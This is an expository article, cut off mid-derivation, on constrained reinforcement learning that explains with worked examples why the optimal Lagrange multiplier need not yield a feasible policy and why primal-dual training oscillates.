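# Why the optimal Lagrange multiplier may not yield a feasible policy in constrained reinforcement learning

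## Constrained decision problems, multipliers and saddle points

Constrained reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible while keeping one or more costs within fixed limits. *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a wireless network whose controller should deliver the highest possible bitrate without exceeding an energy budget. Robots and self-driving cars pose the same kind of problem when they must move quickly while limiting wear or risk.

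A common way to train such an agent is to replace the limit with a penalty. The designer multiplies the cost by a rate, called the Lagrange multiplier, and subtracts it from the reward, and an ordinary learning algorithm maximizes the result. Under mild conditions, there is an optimal multiplier, at which the maximum of the penalized problem equals the most reward that any policy can collect within the limit. Yet an agent that maximizes the penalized reward at this multiplier may exceed the limit. Both statements are theorems, and explaining why they are consistent requires some definitions.

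### Policies, values and budgets

The model is a Markov decision process (MDP). At each step the system is in some state s, the agent takes an action a and receives a reward r(s,a), and the system moves to a next state s′ with probability P(s′|s,a), which depends only on the current state and action. For simplicity, we assume finitely many states and actions. A policy π is the agent's rule for choosing actions. A stationary policy depends only on the current state. It is deterministic if it always gives the same action in a given state, and randomized if it draws an action with probabilities π(a|s). Other policies may depend on the whole history.

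The value of a policy is its expected discounted reward,

V_r(π) = (1 − γ) E[ Σ_t γ^t r(s_t, a_t) ],

where the discount factor γ, at least 0 and below 1, gives later rewards less weight. The factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to one, so that V_r is a weighted average of reward per step. Many papers leave it out, which rescales rewards and budgets and changes nothing else. Others drop discounting and use the long-run average, as Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, do.

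A constrained Markov decision process (CMDP) adds a cost c(s,a), whose value V_c(π) has the same form, and a budget d. The task is to

maximize V_r(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ d.

A policy is feasible if it meets the constraint. The constraint applies to the expected cost, so a feasible policy can exceed the budget in some runs if its cost is low enough in others. With several costs, each has its own budget and multiplier, but one cost is enough to illustrate the points made here.

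The smallest useful example has a single state and two actions. "Fast" has reward 1 and cost 1, "slow" has reward 0 and cost 0, and the budget is 0.3. Let x be the probability of "fast". Then V_r = x and V_c = x, so the constrained optimum is x = 0.3, with reward 0.3. Because this problem can be solved without a multiplier, it is useful for checking what multipliers do.

### Occupancy measures and the linear program

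In a problem with many states, the value depends on the policy in a tangled way, because an action now changes which states come later. A change of variables removes the tangle. If μ is the distribution of the starting state, the occupancy measure of a policy is

ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) Σ_t γ^t Pr(s_t = s, a_t = a),

the discounted share of time that the agent spends in state s taking action a. Exchanging the sum and the expectation in the definition of value gives

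V_r(π) = Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) r(s,a) and V_c(π) = Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) c(s,a).

Both values are linear in ρ. Whatever was complicated about the policy's effect on the future now sits in the question of which ρ are possible, and linear equations answer that too. A non-negative ρ is the occupancy measure of some policy exactly when, for every state s,

Σ_a ρ(s,a) = (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′).

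In these flow constraints, the left side is the share of time spent in s, and the right side adds the inflow from runs that start in s to the inflow from runs that arrive there from elsewhere. Adding the equations over all states shows that the shares sum to one, so the set of possible occupancy measures is a polytope, a bounded region with flat sides. *Linear Programming Methods* (2009), a chapter of course notes on dynamic programming, derives these results and adds the budget as one more linear inequality, Σ ρ(s,a) c(s,a) ≤ d. The CMDP is then a linear program, which maximizes a linear function of ρ under linear constraints.

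To get a policy back from an occupancy measure, divide the time spent on each action by the time spent in the state:

π(a|s) = ρ(s,a) / Σ_{a′} ρ(s,a′).

In states that the agent never visits, any choice will do.

This division can also be used to prove that stationary policies suffice in a CMDP if they may randomize, as the blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* shows. Any policy, even one that depends on its entire history, has an occupancy measure, and the division turns that measure into a stationary policy. Substituting the stationary policy's action probabilities into the flow constraints gives a system of linear equations for the state shares, which has exactly one solution. The original policy's state shares solve this system, so the two policies have the same occupancy measure and therefore the same expected reward and cost.

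### Why a budget can call for randomization

Without a budget, an MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, so randomization does not help here either. A linear function on a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and a corner of this polytope has no more positive entries than there are flow constraints, of which there is one per state. If every state has some chance of being the starting state, each state needs at least one positive entry, so each has exactly one. The corners therefore correspond to policies that choose a single action in each state, which are the deterministic policies.

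The budget cuts the polytope and creates new corners along the cut. These lie partway between old corners, so their policies mix actions. In the small example, the polytope is the segment from x = 0 to x = 1. Its ends are the two deterministic policies, and the budget cuts it at x = 0.3. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* proves that a feasible problem with M constraints has a stationary optimal policy that uses at most M more actions than a deterministic one would. With a single budget, there is therefore an optimal policy that randomizes in at most one state, between two actions.

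Insisting on a deterministic policy can greatly reduce the reward. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example with two states, left and right, in which only the first step counts (γ = 0). Translated into costs, the example lets the agent on the left either stay, for no reward and no cost, or move right, for reward 1 and cost 1. On the right it can only stay, for reward 1 and cost −1. The budget is 0, and the agent starts on the left with probability β, where β is between one half and one. Always moving exceeds the budget, so the best deterministic policy is to always stay, which earns 1 − β. Moving with probability (1 − β)/β meets the budget exactly and earns 2(1 − β), twice as much. The best probability depends on β, whereas an ordinary MDP has a single policy that is optimal from every starting state.

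Deterministic policies are still desirable in practice because, according to the post, a website or car that behaves randomly is awkward to explain and to hold anyone accountable for. But deciding whether any deterministic policy meets a set of constraints is NP-hard, meaning that no efficient general method is known or expected. The proof takes a known hard problem, finding a round trip through a graph that visits every point once, and encodes it as a pair of constraints on how long the agent takes to return to its starting state. If randomized policies are allowed, checking feasibility only requires determining whether a set of linear inequalities has a solution.

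### The Lagrangian and the dual function

Linear programs need a table of all states and actions and a known P, and in reinforcement learning the agent has neither in usable form. This is where the price comes in. The Lagrangian of the CMDP is

L(π,λ) = V_r(π) + λ(d − V_c(π)), with λ ≥ 0.

For a fixed multiplier λ, the term λd is constant, and the rest of the Lagrangian is the value of an ordinary reward, r − λc, which any standard learning algorithm can maximize. Any policy that maximizes this value is a Lagrangian maximizer for this λ, and there may be more than one.

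Solving the CMDP is the same as maximizing the Lagrangian L over policies against an opponent who picks λ after seeing the policy and tries to make L small. If the policy is feasible, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which gives L = V_r(π). If the policy violates the constraint, the opponent can raise λ without limit and push L towards minus infinity.

Now reverse the order and let the policy respond to the price. The dual function is the largest value of the Lagrangian at a given multiplier:

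D(λ) = max_π L(π,λ).

By weak duality, the maximum of the Lagrangian L over all policies is never below the constrained optimum for any multiplier λ ≥ 0. A feasible policy has d − V_c(π) ≥ 0, so its Lagrangian is at least its reward, and the maximum over all policies is at least as large. The dual problem is to find the multiplier that makes this bound tightest. This problem is convenient because L is a straight line in λ for each policy, and the maximum of straight lines is a convex function.

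For the example,

L = x + λ(0.3 − x) = (1 − λ)x + 0.3λ.

When λ is below 1, the coefficient of x is positive, so the maximum is at x = 1 and D(λ) = 1 − 0.7λ. When λ is above 1, the coefficient is negative, so the maximum is at x = 0 and D(λ) = 0.3λ. The bound is 1 at λ = 0, which is useless, 0.65 at λ = 0.5, and 0.6 at λ = 2. The two lines meet at λ = 1, where both equal 0.3. The minimum of the dual function is therefore 0.3, which equals the constrained optimum, and it occurs at a kink. On each side of the kink, the slope is the maximizing policy's unused budget: −0.7 on the left, where "fast" exceeds the budget by 0.7, and 0.3 on the right, where "slow" uses none of it. Kinks are common in these problems, and *Convergence and Sample Complexity of Natural Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes the dual function as convex but often not differentiable.

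### Why the gap closes

Strong duality holds when the lowest dual value equals the constrained optimum, and any difference between the two is the duality gap. In convex optimization, strong duality usually follows from a concave objective on a convex feasible set together with Slater's condition, which requires at least one policy that stays strictly under budget, V_c(π̄) ≤ d − ξ for some ξ > 0. Slater's condition is rarely a problem, since there is often some cautious policy that keeps V_c low. In the example, "slow" meets it with ξ = 0.3.

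Non-concavity looks like a serious obstacle, though. Ding and colleagues prove that in some CMDPs the reward is not concave in the policy parameters and the feasible set is not convex. For example, suppose an agent faces two doors in a row, with a reward of 1 behind the second and no discounting. One policy opens neither door and earns 0, while another opens both and earns 1. Averaging their action probabilities gives a policy that opens each door it reaches with probability 1/2, so it gets through both with probability 1/4 and earns 1/4 on average. If the reward were concave, this policy would earn at least 1/2.

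Averaging the two occupancy measures does better. The policy recovered from the average still opens the first door half the time, but it always opens the second, because only the successful policy ever reached that door. The recovered policy's reward is 1/2, the mean of the original policies' rewards of 0 and 1.

*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves strong duality, and the core of the proof is that P(b), the best reward attainable with budget b, is concave in b. For two budgets b₁ and b₂, the proof averages the occupancy measures of their best policies with weights w and 1 − w. The set of occupancy measures is convex, so the average belongs to some policy. By linearity, that policy uses a budget of at most w b₁ + (1 − w) b₂ and obtains reward w P(b₁) + (1 − w) P(b₂). The best reward for the averaged budget is at least that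 large, so P is concave. Together with Slater's condition, this gives strong duality by a standard theorem. The proof does not require the value to be concave in the policy.

There is a picture behind the theorem. Plot every attainable pair of cost and reward. The region is convex, because occupancy measures can be averaged, and so some straight line touches it from above at the constrained optimum. The slope of that line is the optimal multiplier. Boyd and Vandenberghe, in *Convex Optimization*, explain the role of Slater's condition in the same terms: it keeps the line from being vertical, in which case no finite price would correspond to it. (For a CMDP with finitely many states and actions, linear programming already guarantees strong duality whenever the problem is feasible, and Slater's condition mainly serves to bound the multiplier.)

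If λ* is an optimal multiplier, raising the budget d by a small amount δ increases the best reward by at most λ*δ. In the example, P(b) = b up to b = 1, so the best reward rises by as much as the budget does, and λ* = 1. Ding and colleagues also bound the multiplier from above by (V_r* − V_r(π̄))/ξ, where V_r* is the constrained optimum and π̄ is the policy from Slater's condition. In the example this bound is (0.3 − 0)/0.3 = 1, so it happens to be exact.

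Strong duality holds over the set of all policies, but a neural network can represent only some of them. Paternain and colleagues show that the resulting duality gap is small if the network is flexible enough. When it can imitate any policy to within ε in every state, the occupancy measures differ by at most ε/(1 − γ), and the gap shrinks along with that error. Strong duality can fail in a more basic way when the transition probabilities are uncertain and the designer wants the best worst case. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) constructs an example in which one probability lies between two bounds, and finds a positive gap that vanishes when the bounds coincide. The proof above does not apply here because the worst-case transitions can differ from one policy to the next, so there is no longer one fixed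 set of flow constraints on which both values are linear. For an ordinary CMDP, however, strong duality still holds, and Altman had already obtained a zero gap through a pair of linear programs in *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria*.

### Complementary slackness and the saddle point

Strong duality says something about policies too. Let π* be an optimal policy for the CMDP and λ* an optimal multiplier. Then

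V_r(π*) = D(λ*) ≥ L(π*,λ*) = V_r(π*) + λ*(d − V_c(π*)) ≥ V_r(π*).

The chain starts and ends with the same number, so every inequality in it is an equality. The last one gives complementary slackness, λ*(d − V_c(π*)) = 0, so either the optimal policy's cost equals the budget d or the multiplier λ* is zero. The first one shows that π* maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*, which Calvo-Fullana and colleagues state as a separate proposition.

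Together these make (π*, λ*) a saddle point of the Lagrangian:

L(π,λ*) ≤ L(π*,λ*) ≤ L(π*,λ) for every policy π and every λ ≥ 0.

The left inequality means that no other policy has a higher Lagrangian at λ*. The right inequality means that no other multiplier gives this policy a smaller Lagrangian. This enforces the constraint, because a larger multiplier would lower the Lagrangian of any policy that violated it. A saddle point satisfies both inequalities and therefore solves the CMDP, but maximizing the penalized reward at λ* guarantees only the left one.

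In the example, the saddle point is x = 0.3 with λ = 1. At x = 0.3, the Lagrangian equals 0.3(1 − λ) + 0.3λ = 0.3, so changing λ cannot lower it. At λ = 1, the dual function is 0.3, so no other x can give a higher value. Complementary slackness also holds, because λ is positive and the constraint holds with equality at x = 0.3. Minimizing the dual function recovers the correct value, 0.3, and the corresponding multiplier, 1, but does not determine which x an agent will choose at that multiplier.

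## Why maximizing the Lagrangian at the optimal multiplier can break the constraint

Maximizing the Lagrangian exactly at the exact optimal multiplier λ* can still produce a policy that violates the constraint. Finding λ* is the easy part of constrained reinforcement learning. The dual problem has only one variable per constraint, and the dual function is convex for any MDP, so gradient descent can find its minimum. Paternain and colleagues concluded in 2019 that gradient descent on the multiplier therefore solves the constrained problem. It does give the right optimal value, but Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues pointed out in 2021 that it may not give the right policy.

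### Which maximizers solve the CMDP

Strong duality makes every optimal policy a Lagrangian maximizer at λ*, as the chain of inequalities in the previous section showed. To see why the converse fails, take any maximizer π at λ*. Its Lagrangian equals D(λ*), which equals the constrained optimum V_r*. Writing out the Lagrangian and rearranging gives

V_r(π) = V_r* + λ*(V_c(π) − d).

A maximizer whose V_c(π) exceeds the limit d by 0.1 therefore has a reward 0.1λ* higher than the constrained optimum, and one whose V_c(π) is 0.1 below d has a reward 0.1λ* lower. Both have the same Lagrangian value because the term λ*(d − V_c(π)) exactly cancels the difference in reward. A maximizer solves the CMDP only if it is feasible and this term is zero. When λ* is positive, V_c(π) must equal d, and maximizing the Lagrangian does not ensure that.

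In the running example, the Lagrangian at λ = 1 is x + (0.3 − x) = 0.3, so every x from 0 to 1 is a maximizer. These include always choosing "fast", which earns 1 but exceeds the budget by 0.7, and always choosing "slow", which is feasible but earns nothing. No multiplier makes x = 0.3 the only maximizer. For example, the only maximizer is x = 1 at λ = 0.99 and x = 0 at λ = 1.01.

The penalized reward r − λ*c does not include the budget. In the example, λ* = 1 for every budget strictly between 0 and 1, so agents with budgets of 0.3 and 0.8 would both train on a reward of zero for either action. They need different policies, and no learning algorithm can produce the right policy for both from the same reward.

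The starting distribution can be missing from the priced problem in the same way. Take the two-state example from Csaba Szepesvári's blog post *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, in which the agent starts on the left with probability β, between one half and one, and has a budget of 0. If it moves right with probability q, its reward is βq + (1 − β) and its cost is βq − (1 − β), so

L = (1 − λ)βq + (1 + λ)(1 − β).

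The coefficient of q is zero at λ = 1, where the Lagrangian equals the constrained optimum, 2(1 − β). So λ* = 1 regardless of β, but the optimal probability of moving, (1 − β)/β, is 2/3 for β = 0.6 and 1/9 for β = 0.9. For β = 0.75, the optimal policy earns a reward of 0.5. Always moving also maximizes the Lagrangian, but it earns 1 and exceeds the budget by 0.5. Never moving maximizes it too, but earns 0.25 and leaves 0.25 of the budget unused.

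### Why solvers return a corner

The set of occupancy measures is a polytope, and the penalized reward (reward minus λ times cost) is linear on it. Its maximizers therefore form a face of the polytope, which may be a single corner, an edge between two corners, or something larger. At λ*, the constraint boundary crosses this face, so some maximizers violate the constraint. The constrained optimum lies where the boundary and the face intersect.

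Standard algorithms return a deterministic policy. Q-learning, for example, estimates the value of each action in each state and takes the best one, breaking ties by an arbitrary rule. A deterministic policy is enough for an ordinary MDP. But if no deterministic policy is optimal for the CMDP, such an algorithm fails at every multiplier, including λ*. Szepesvári uses the term "scalarization fallacy" for the belief that the right multiplier reduces a CMDP to an MDP.

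We can say more about what such an algorithm might return. Any optimal occupancy measure is a weighted average of corners. The average attains the maximum of the priced reward and no corner can exceed it, so every corner in the average must attain it as well. If λ* is positive, the optimal occupancy measure costs exactly d, so the costs of these corners average to d. None of them can cost exactly d, since it would then be an optimal deterministic policy. At least one corner must therefore exceed the budget, and at least one must fall short of it. (If λ* were zero, all these corners would earn the highest possible reward, and at least one would be within the budget, so there would be an optimal deterministic policy after all.)

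This situation is typical. A finite CMDP has finitely many deterministic policies, each with a single cost. When λ* is positive, a deterministic policy can be optimal only if its cost equals the budget, so this can happen for at most finitely many budgets. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues also expect the failure to be widespread, because every unconstrained MDP has a deterministic optimal policy and many constrained ones do not. In those constrained problems, the Lagrangian at λ* must have several maximizers.

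This matters more when the corners are further apart in cost. If the two nearest deterministic policies have costs of 0.29 and 0.31 and the budget is 0.3, few designers will mind a violation of 0.01. In the running example, the costs are 0 and 1. A large CMDP has many deterministic policies, and some may have costs close to the budget, but this is not guaranteed.

Algorithms that can represent randomized policies are not restricted to corners, but they can still stop at the wrong point. Suppose a policy-gradient method, which adjusts action probabilities in small steps to increase the priced reward, starts the running example at x = 0.8 with the multiplier fixed at 1. The gradient is zero at every x, so the method stays at x = 0.8 and exceeds the budget by 0.5.

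### What the kink means

The same problem appears as a kink in the dual function, where the slope jumps from −0.7, the unused budget of "fast", to 0.3, the unused budget of "slow". In general, the unused budget d − V_c(π) of any policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at λ is a subgradient of the dual function at λ. Subgradients generalize derivatives to functions with kinks. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues use this fact, a case of Danskin's theorem, to show that adjusting the multiplier by the unused budget descends the dual function.

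At a kink, the subgradients range from the slope on the left to the slope on the right, and each corresponds to a maximizer with a different cost. The difference between the two slopes is therefore how much the maximizers' costs can differ. The constrained optimum is the maximizer that corresponds to a subgradient of zero. If the dual function were smooth at a positive λ*, its slope there would be zero, so every maximizer would have a cost equal to the budget and solve the CMDP.

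When there is only one constraint, a crude remedy is to set the multiplier slightly above λ*. The dual function is convex, so its slope is never negative to the right of its minimum. At any multiplier above λ*, every maximizer therefore has d − V_c(π) ≥ 0 and is feasible. The resulting policy's reward falls short of the optimum by λ* times the unused budget. This loss is half of the optimal reward in the two-state example with β = 0.75, and all of it in the running example.

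### How much randomization an optimum needs

A policy can match an optimal policy in every state but one, maximize the Lagrangian at λ*, and still break the constraint. With one budget, some optimal policy randomizes in at most one state, between two actions. Replacing the random choice with either action gives a deterministic policy that also maximizes the Lagrangian at λ*. If neither deterministic policy is optimal, one exceeds the budget and the other uses less than all of it.

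With m budgets, some optimal stationary policy randomizes in at most m states, a bound that Altman's textbook on CMDPs also gives. Such a policy may still randomize every time it visits one of these states. *Constrained Discounted Dynamic Programming* shows that some optimal policies instead change over time and randomize only a limited number of times in any run, with the limit set by the number of constraints. For long-run averages, *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves that randomizing in m states is enough if each deterministic policy eventually confines the agent to a single group of states, wherever it starts. The next example violates this condition, and its optimum needs more randomization.

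### The monitoring problem

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues consider an agent that has to monitor two regions, R1 and R2. It must spend at least a third of its time in each, and as much of the remaining time as possible in another place, R0. From R0 it has to move to R1 or R2, and from either region it can only stay or return to R0.

Here, the agent earns reward 1 for each step in R0. It has two costs, one for time outside R1 and one for time outside R2, each with a budget of 2/3. Let v0, v1 and v2 be the long-run shares of time in R0, R1 and R2. The constraints require v1 and v2 to be at least 1/3, so v0 can be at most 1/3. The agent reaches this maximum by choosing each of its two available actions with probability 1/2 in every state, which makes all three shares equal. The constrained optimum is therefore 1/3.

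The Lagrangian is

L = v0 + λ1(v1 − 1/3) + λ2(v2 − 1/3).

Up to a constant, the Lagrangian reward for a step is 1 in R0, λ1 in R1 and λ2 in R2. Which policies maximize the Lagrangian depends on which of these rewards is largest, but the agent cannot stay in R0.

| Multipliers | What maximizes the priced reward | Why it does not solve the CMDP |
|---|---|---|
| λ1 and λ2 both below 1 | Being in R0 every other step | R1 and R2 together get half the time and need two thirds |
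| λ1 above 1 and above λ2 | Staying in R1 | R2 gets no time |
| λ2 above 1 and above λ1 | Staying in R2 | R1 gets no time |
| One multiplier equal to 1, the other below 1 | Any division of time between R0 and the region with multiplier 1 | The other region gets no time |
| λ1 = λ2, both above 1 | Staying in either region | The agent earns no reward |
| λ1 = λ2 = 1 | Any policy | Most policies violate a constraint or earn too little |

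The optimal multipliers are λ1 = λ2 = 1. The equal-shares policy meets both constraints exactly, so its Lagrangian is 1/3 at any multipliers, and the dual function is therefore never below 1/3. At (1, 1) the Lagrangian is v0 + v1 + v2 − 2/3, which is 1/3 for every policy because the shares add up to one, so the dual function reaches its minimum there.

With these multipliers, an agent receives the same reward at every step whatever it does, so every policy maximizes the Lagrangian. Strong duality holds, and the optimal policy is among the maximizers, but Calvo-Fullana and colleagues observe that choosing an optimal policy from this set requires solving the original problem again.

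Setting the multipliers above their optimal values does not help here, unlike in the problems with a single budget. A deterministic stationary policy that starts in R0 always leaves R0 for the same region, so it never reaches the other one and violates a constraint whatever the multipliers are. To meet both constraints, the agent must either randomize or remember some of its past. With memory it can, for example, repeat the cycle R0, R1, R1, R0, R2, R2, which divides its time equally among the three regions without randomization.

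The example also shows why the bound for long-run averages needs its condition. An agent that always stays in its current region can end up in either of two places, depending on where it starts. If the agent starts in a fixed state, a stationary policy achieves equal shares only if its probability of leaving R1 equals its probability of choosing R1 from R0, and likewise for R2. These probabilities must all lie strictly between 0 and 1, so every optimal stationary policy randomizes in three states, although there are only two constraints.

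All policies tie in this example because the reward and the two monitored shares add up to one. A small change to the rewards would break some of the ties, but the general argument about corners only requires the optimal policy to tie with one that violates the constraint. At least one such tie exists whenever a CMDP has no deterministic optimum.

### Why a saddle point is more than a multiplier

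These failures can seem to contradict the fact that saddle points solve the CMDP. To see that they do not, suppose (π̂, λ̂) is a saddle point over all policies and all λ ≥ 0. Then π̂ must be feasible, for the reason given earlier. Comparing λ̂ with a multiplier of zero gives λ̂(d − V_c(π̂)) ≤ 0. Neither factor is negative, so the product is zero and L(π̂,λ̂) = V_r(π̂). For any other feasible policy π,

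V_r(π) ≤ L(π,λ̂) ≤ L(π̂,λ̂) = V_r(π̂).

So π̂ is optimal. The proof relies on π̂ maximizing the Lagrangian at λ̂ and on λ̂ minimizing it at π̂. If a designer keeps λ̂, discards π̂ and maximizes the Lagrangian again, the new policy is guaranteed to meet only the first condition.

Szepesvári explains the difference with rock-paper-scissors. If Bob plays each move with probability 1/3, Alice's average winnings are zero whatever she does, so always playing rock is a best response. But Bob can then switch to paper and win every round. When Bob is free to respond, Alice is protected only if she also plays each move with probability 1/3.

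In a CMDP, the policy plays Alice's part and the multiplier plays Bob's. In the running example, every policy has a Lagrangian of 0.3 at λ = 1. If the policy always chooses "fast", Bob can lower the Lagrangian to 1 − 2 × 0.7 = −0.4 by raising the multiplier to 2. If it always chooses "slow", he can lower the Lagrangian to 0 by setting the multiplier to 0. At x = 0.3, the Lagrangian stays at 0.3 whatever multiplier he chooses. When a designer fixes the multiplier at λ*, Bob can no longer respond, so the agent has no reason to prefer x = 0.3.

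### Saddle points in restricted classes

The proof that saddle points are optimal also assumed that the multiplier could take any non-negative value. Restricting that range can create saddle points that are not optimal. This is a practical problem in offline reinforcement learning, where the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. *Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning under Partial Data Coverage* (Hong and Tewari, 2025) studies when the problem arises and how to prevent it.

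Their method starts from the linear program over occupancy measures and attaches multipliers to the flow constraints as well as to the budgets. Consider first a problem without budgets. With a multiplier h(s) for each state, and μ again the starting distribution, the Lagrangian is

L(ρ,h) = Σ_{s,a} ρ(s,a) r(s,a) + Σ_s h(s) [ (1 − γ) μ(s) + γ Σ_{s′,a′} P(s|s′,a′) ρ(s′,a′) − Σ_a ρ(s,a) ].

The bracket is zero in every state if ρ is a possible occupancy measure. The optimal h is the value function of an optimal policy, the expected discounted reward from each state onwards. In a large problem, the algorithm cannot search over all ρ and h, so it searches over limited classes of functions, such as those a neural network can represent. Ideally, it would be enough for these classes to contain the true solution.

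Hong and Tewari give a counterexample with a discount factor of 1/2. From the start, "left" leads to state A or state B with equal probability, while "right" leads to A with probability 1/4 and to B with probability 3/4. A gives a reward of 1 per step forever. From B, "left" leads with equal probability to a state that gives a reward of 4 per step forever or to one that gives no reward, while "right" reaches the rewarding state with probability only 1/4. "Left" is therefore the best action in B. If the agent takes it there, A and B have equal value, so both actions at the start are equally good.

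Now suppose the class for h contains only the optimal value function, and the class for ρ contains the optimal occupancy measure and one invalid measure. The invalid measure describes taking "right" at the start and then spending all the remaining time in A. This is impossible because "right" usually leads to B, but both measures have the same Lagrangian value at the optimal h. A different h could penalize the impossible flow, but the class contains only the optimal one. The invalid measure is therefore part of a saddle point. Because it assigns no time to B, it doesn't determine which action to take there, so the algorithm chooses one at random. The resulting policy earns 13/16 of the optimal reward.

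Fixing the multiplier of a CMDP at λ* reduces the class of multipliers to λ* alone. Every policy that maximizes the Lagrangian at λ* then forms a saddle point with it, including policies that exceed the budget.

The remedy is to assume that the class for h contains the value function of every stationary policy. Let (ρ̂, ĥ) be a saddle point within the classes, π̂ the policy recovered from ρ̂, and h_π̂ the value function of π̂. Then

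V_r(π*) = L(ρ*,ĥ) ≤ L(ρ̂,ĥ) ≤ L(ρ̂,h_π̂) = V_r(π̂).

The first equality holds because ρ* satisfies the flow constraints, so the choice of h doesn't affect the Lagrangian. The inequalities follow from the definition of a saddle point, and the second requires h_π̂ to be in the class. The last equality holds because the Lagrangian reduces to a policy's reward when the multiplier is that policy's own value function, even if ρ̂ is not a possible occupancy measure. So π̂ is optimal.

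For problems with budgets, Hong and Tewari make the corresponding assumption about functions that assign a value to each action in each state. They also assume that the dataset covers what an optimal policy does and that some policy satisfies every constraint with a known margin. Then, with high probability, a saddle point that the algorithm computes from n samples comes within order 1/√n of the optimal reward and exceeds no budget by more than that order. Their method needs on the order of 1/ε² samples for an accuracy of ε, while an earlier remedy for offline learning without budgets, which added a regularization term, needed on the order of 1/ε⁴.

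The assumption is demanding because the class must represent the values of bad policies as well as good ones. Hong and Tewari leave open whether a weaker assumption would suffice. The theorem's guarantee also covers only a policy found jointly with its multipliers, not a policy that an agent learns afterwards from the optimal multiplier alone.

### When the multiplier is enough

If the Lagrangian has only one maximizer at λ*, that maximizer is optimal, because every optimal policy is a maximizer. (Policies that differ only in states the agent never visits count as one here.) Calvo-Fullana and colleagues add that in this case the maximizers approach the optimal policy as training updates the multiplier. Maximizing the Lagrangian at λ* is an unconstrained MDP problem, which always has a deterministic solution, so a unique maximizer is deterministic. If λ* is positive, the cost of this policy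 is exactly d.

Suppose the running example had a third action, "medium", with reward 0.6 and cost 0.3. Always choosing "medium" would then be optimal for the budget of 0.3. At λ = 1, the priced reward is 0.3 for "medium" and 0 for the other two actions, so the solver finds the optimal policy. It also does so for every other λ strictly between 4/7 and 2, a range over which the dual function is flat. The endpoints of this range are also optimal multipliers, but there "medium" ties with another action, and the solver may return that action instead. The solver can also fail if the budget rises to 0.31. The optimal policy then mixes "medium" with a little "fast", the only optimal multiplier is 4/7, and the solver may return "fast", which has a cost of 1.

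Recovery is also straightforward if the constraint does not bind, meaning that the agent would stay within the budget even if it ignored the cost. In the original example with a budget of 1.2, λ* = 0 and the only maximizer is "fast", which is feasible. But λ* = 0 does not guarantee that every maximizer is feasible. If two actions tie for the highest reward and only one fits the budget, both maximize the Lagrangian at λ = 0. A small positive multiplier breaks the tie in favour of the lower-cost action.

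When the optimal policy has to randomize, no multiplier makes it the unique maximizer of the Lagrangian. Adding an entropy bonus, which rewards randomness, can make the maximizer unique, but it changes the problem slightly. Without such a change, an algorithm that keeps adjusting the multiplier near the optimal value λ* can switch back and forth between policies that exceed the constraint's limit and policies that stay below it.

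## Why primal-dual training oscillates

Nobody knows the optimal multiplier λ* in advance, so training has to find the multiplier and the policy together. Primal-dual methods improve the policy on the priced reward r − λc and adjust the multiplier by the rule

λ ← max(0, λ + η(V_c(π) − d)),

where η is the step size. OmniSafe's *Lagrangian Methods*, a documentation page for a software library for safe reinforcement learning, gives the same rule. The multiplier rises while the policy exceeds the budget and falls while the policy stays below it. If the policy maximizes the priced reward and the multiplier no longer moves, the two form a saddle point, so training that settled in this way would solve the CMDP. In the running example it doesn't settle. How it fails depends on how far the policy moves between updates of the multiplier.

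### Dual descent jumps between extremes

In dual descent, the agent solves the priced problem exactly before each update of the multiplier. In the running example, with λ starting at 0 and η = 0.1, the agent chooses "fast" and exceeds the budget by 0.7, so λ rises by 0.07. This continues for 15 rounds, until λ reaches 1.05. Now "slow" is optimal and leaves 0.3 of the budget unused, so λ falls by 0.03 per round, to 1.02 and then 0.99. At 0.99 the agent switches back to "fast" and λ rises to 1.06. From then on the pattern repeats every ten rounds, with "fast" in three and "slow" in seven.

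A smaller step size η can bring the multiplier λ as close to λ* as the designer likes, but it doesn't improve the policy. Once λ has reached 1, it stays between 1 − 0.3η and 1 + 0.7η. Every policy during training still has x = 0 or x = 1, so whenever the designer stops, the last policy either earns nothing or exceeds the budget by 0.7.

Calvo-Fullana and colleagues show the same switching on the monitoring problem, where an agent has to spend a third of its time in each of two regions. They ran 1,000 rollouts of ten steps with η = 0.5, using a policy that maximizes the Lagrangian for the current multipliers. In rollout 989, the multiplier for region R1 rose above 1, and the policy in R1 changed from always leaving to always staying. The agent did not spend exactly a third of its time in R1 in any single rollout, although it did on average over all rollouts.

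### Gradual updates go round in circles

These jumps might come from fully solving the Lagrangian problem for each multiplier. Most practical algorithms move the policy a little at a time, so we should check whether small steps in both the policy and the multiplier can reach x = 0.3.

Natural policy gradient is a policy-gradient method that scales its steps by how much they change the action probabilities. With a single state and two actions, it acts on the log-odds θ = ln(x/(1 − x)), adding an amount proportional to the difference between the two priced rewards. This difference is 1 − λ in the running example. If the steps are very small, we can treat training as continuous, so θ' = 1 − λ, where the prime denotes the rate of change. Since dx/dθ = x(1 − x), the pair evolves as

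x' = x(1 − x)(1 − λ),

λ' = x − 0.3.

(This leaves out the rule that λ cannot go below zero, which matters only on wide swings.)

A cycle can start with λ = 1 and x above 0.3. The policy exceeds the budget, so λ rises above 1 and x begins to fall. When x reaches 0.3, the policy is correct, but λ is at its highest, so x keeps falling. λ now starts to fall too, and when it returns to 1, x stops falling and the policy is at its most cautious. The same sequence then repeats with the directions reversed. Each variable is furthest from its correct value when the other is correct, much as a pendulum moves fastest when it passes its resting point.

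A pendulum without friction never stops, and neither does this system. Consider the quantity

H = (λ − 1)²/2 − 0.3 ln x − 0.7 ln(1 − x).

Its rate of change is

H' = (λ − 1)λ' + [−0.3/x + 0.7/(1 − x)] x'.

The bracket equals (x − 0.3)/(x(1 − x)), so substituting the two equations gives

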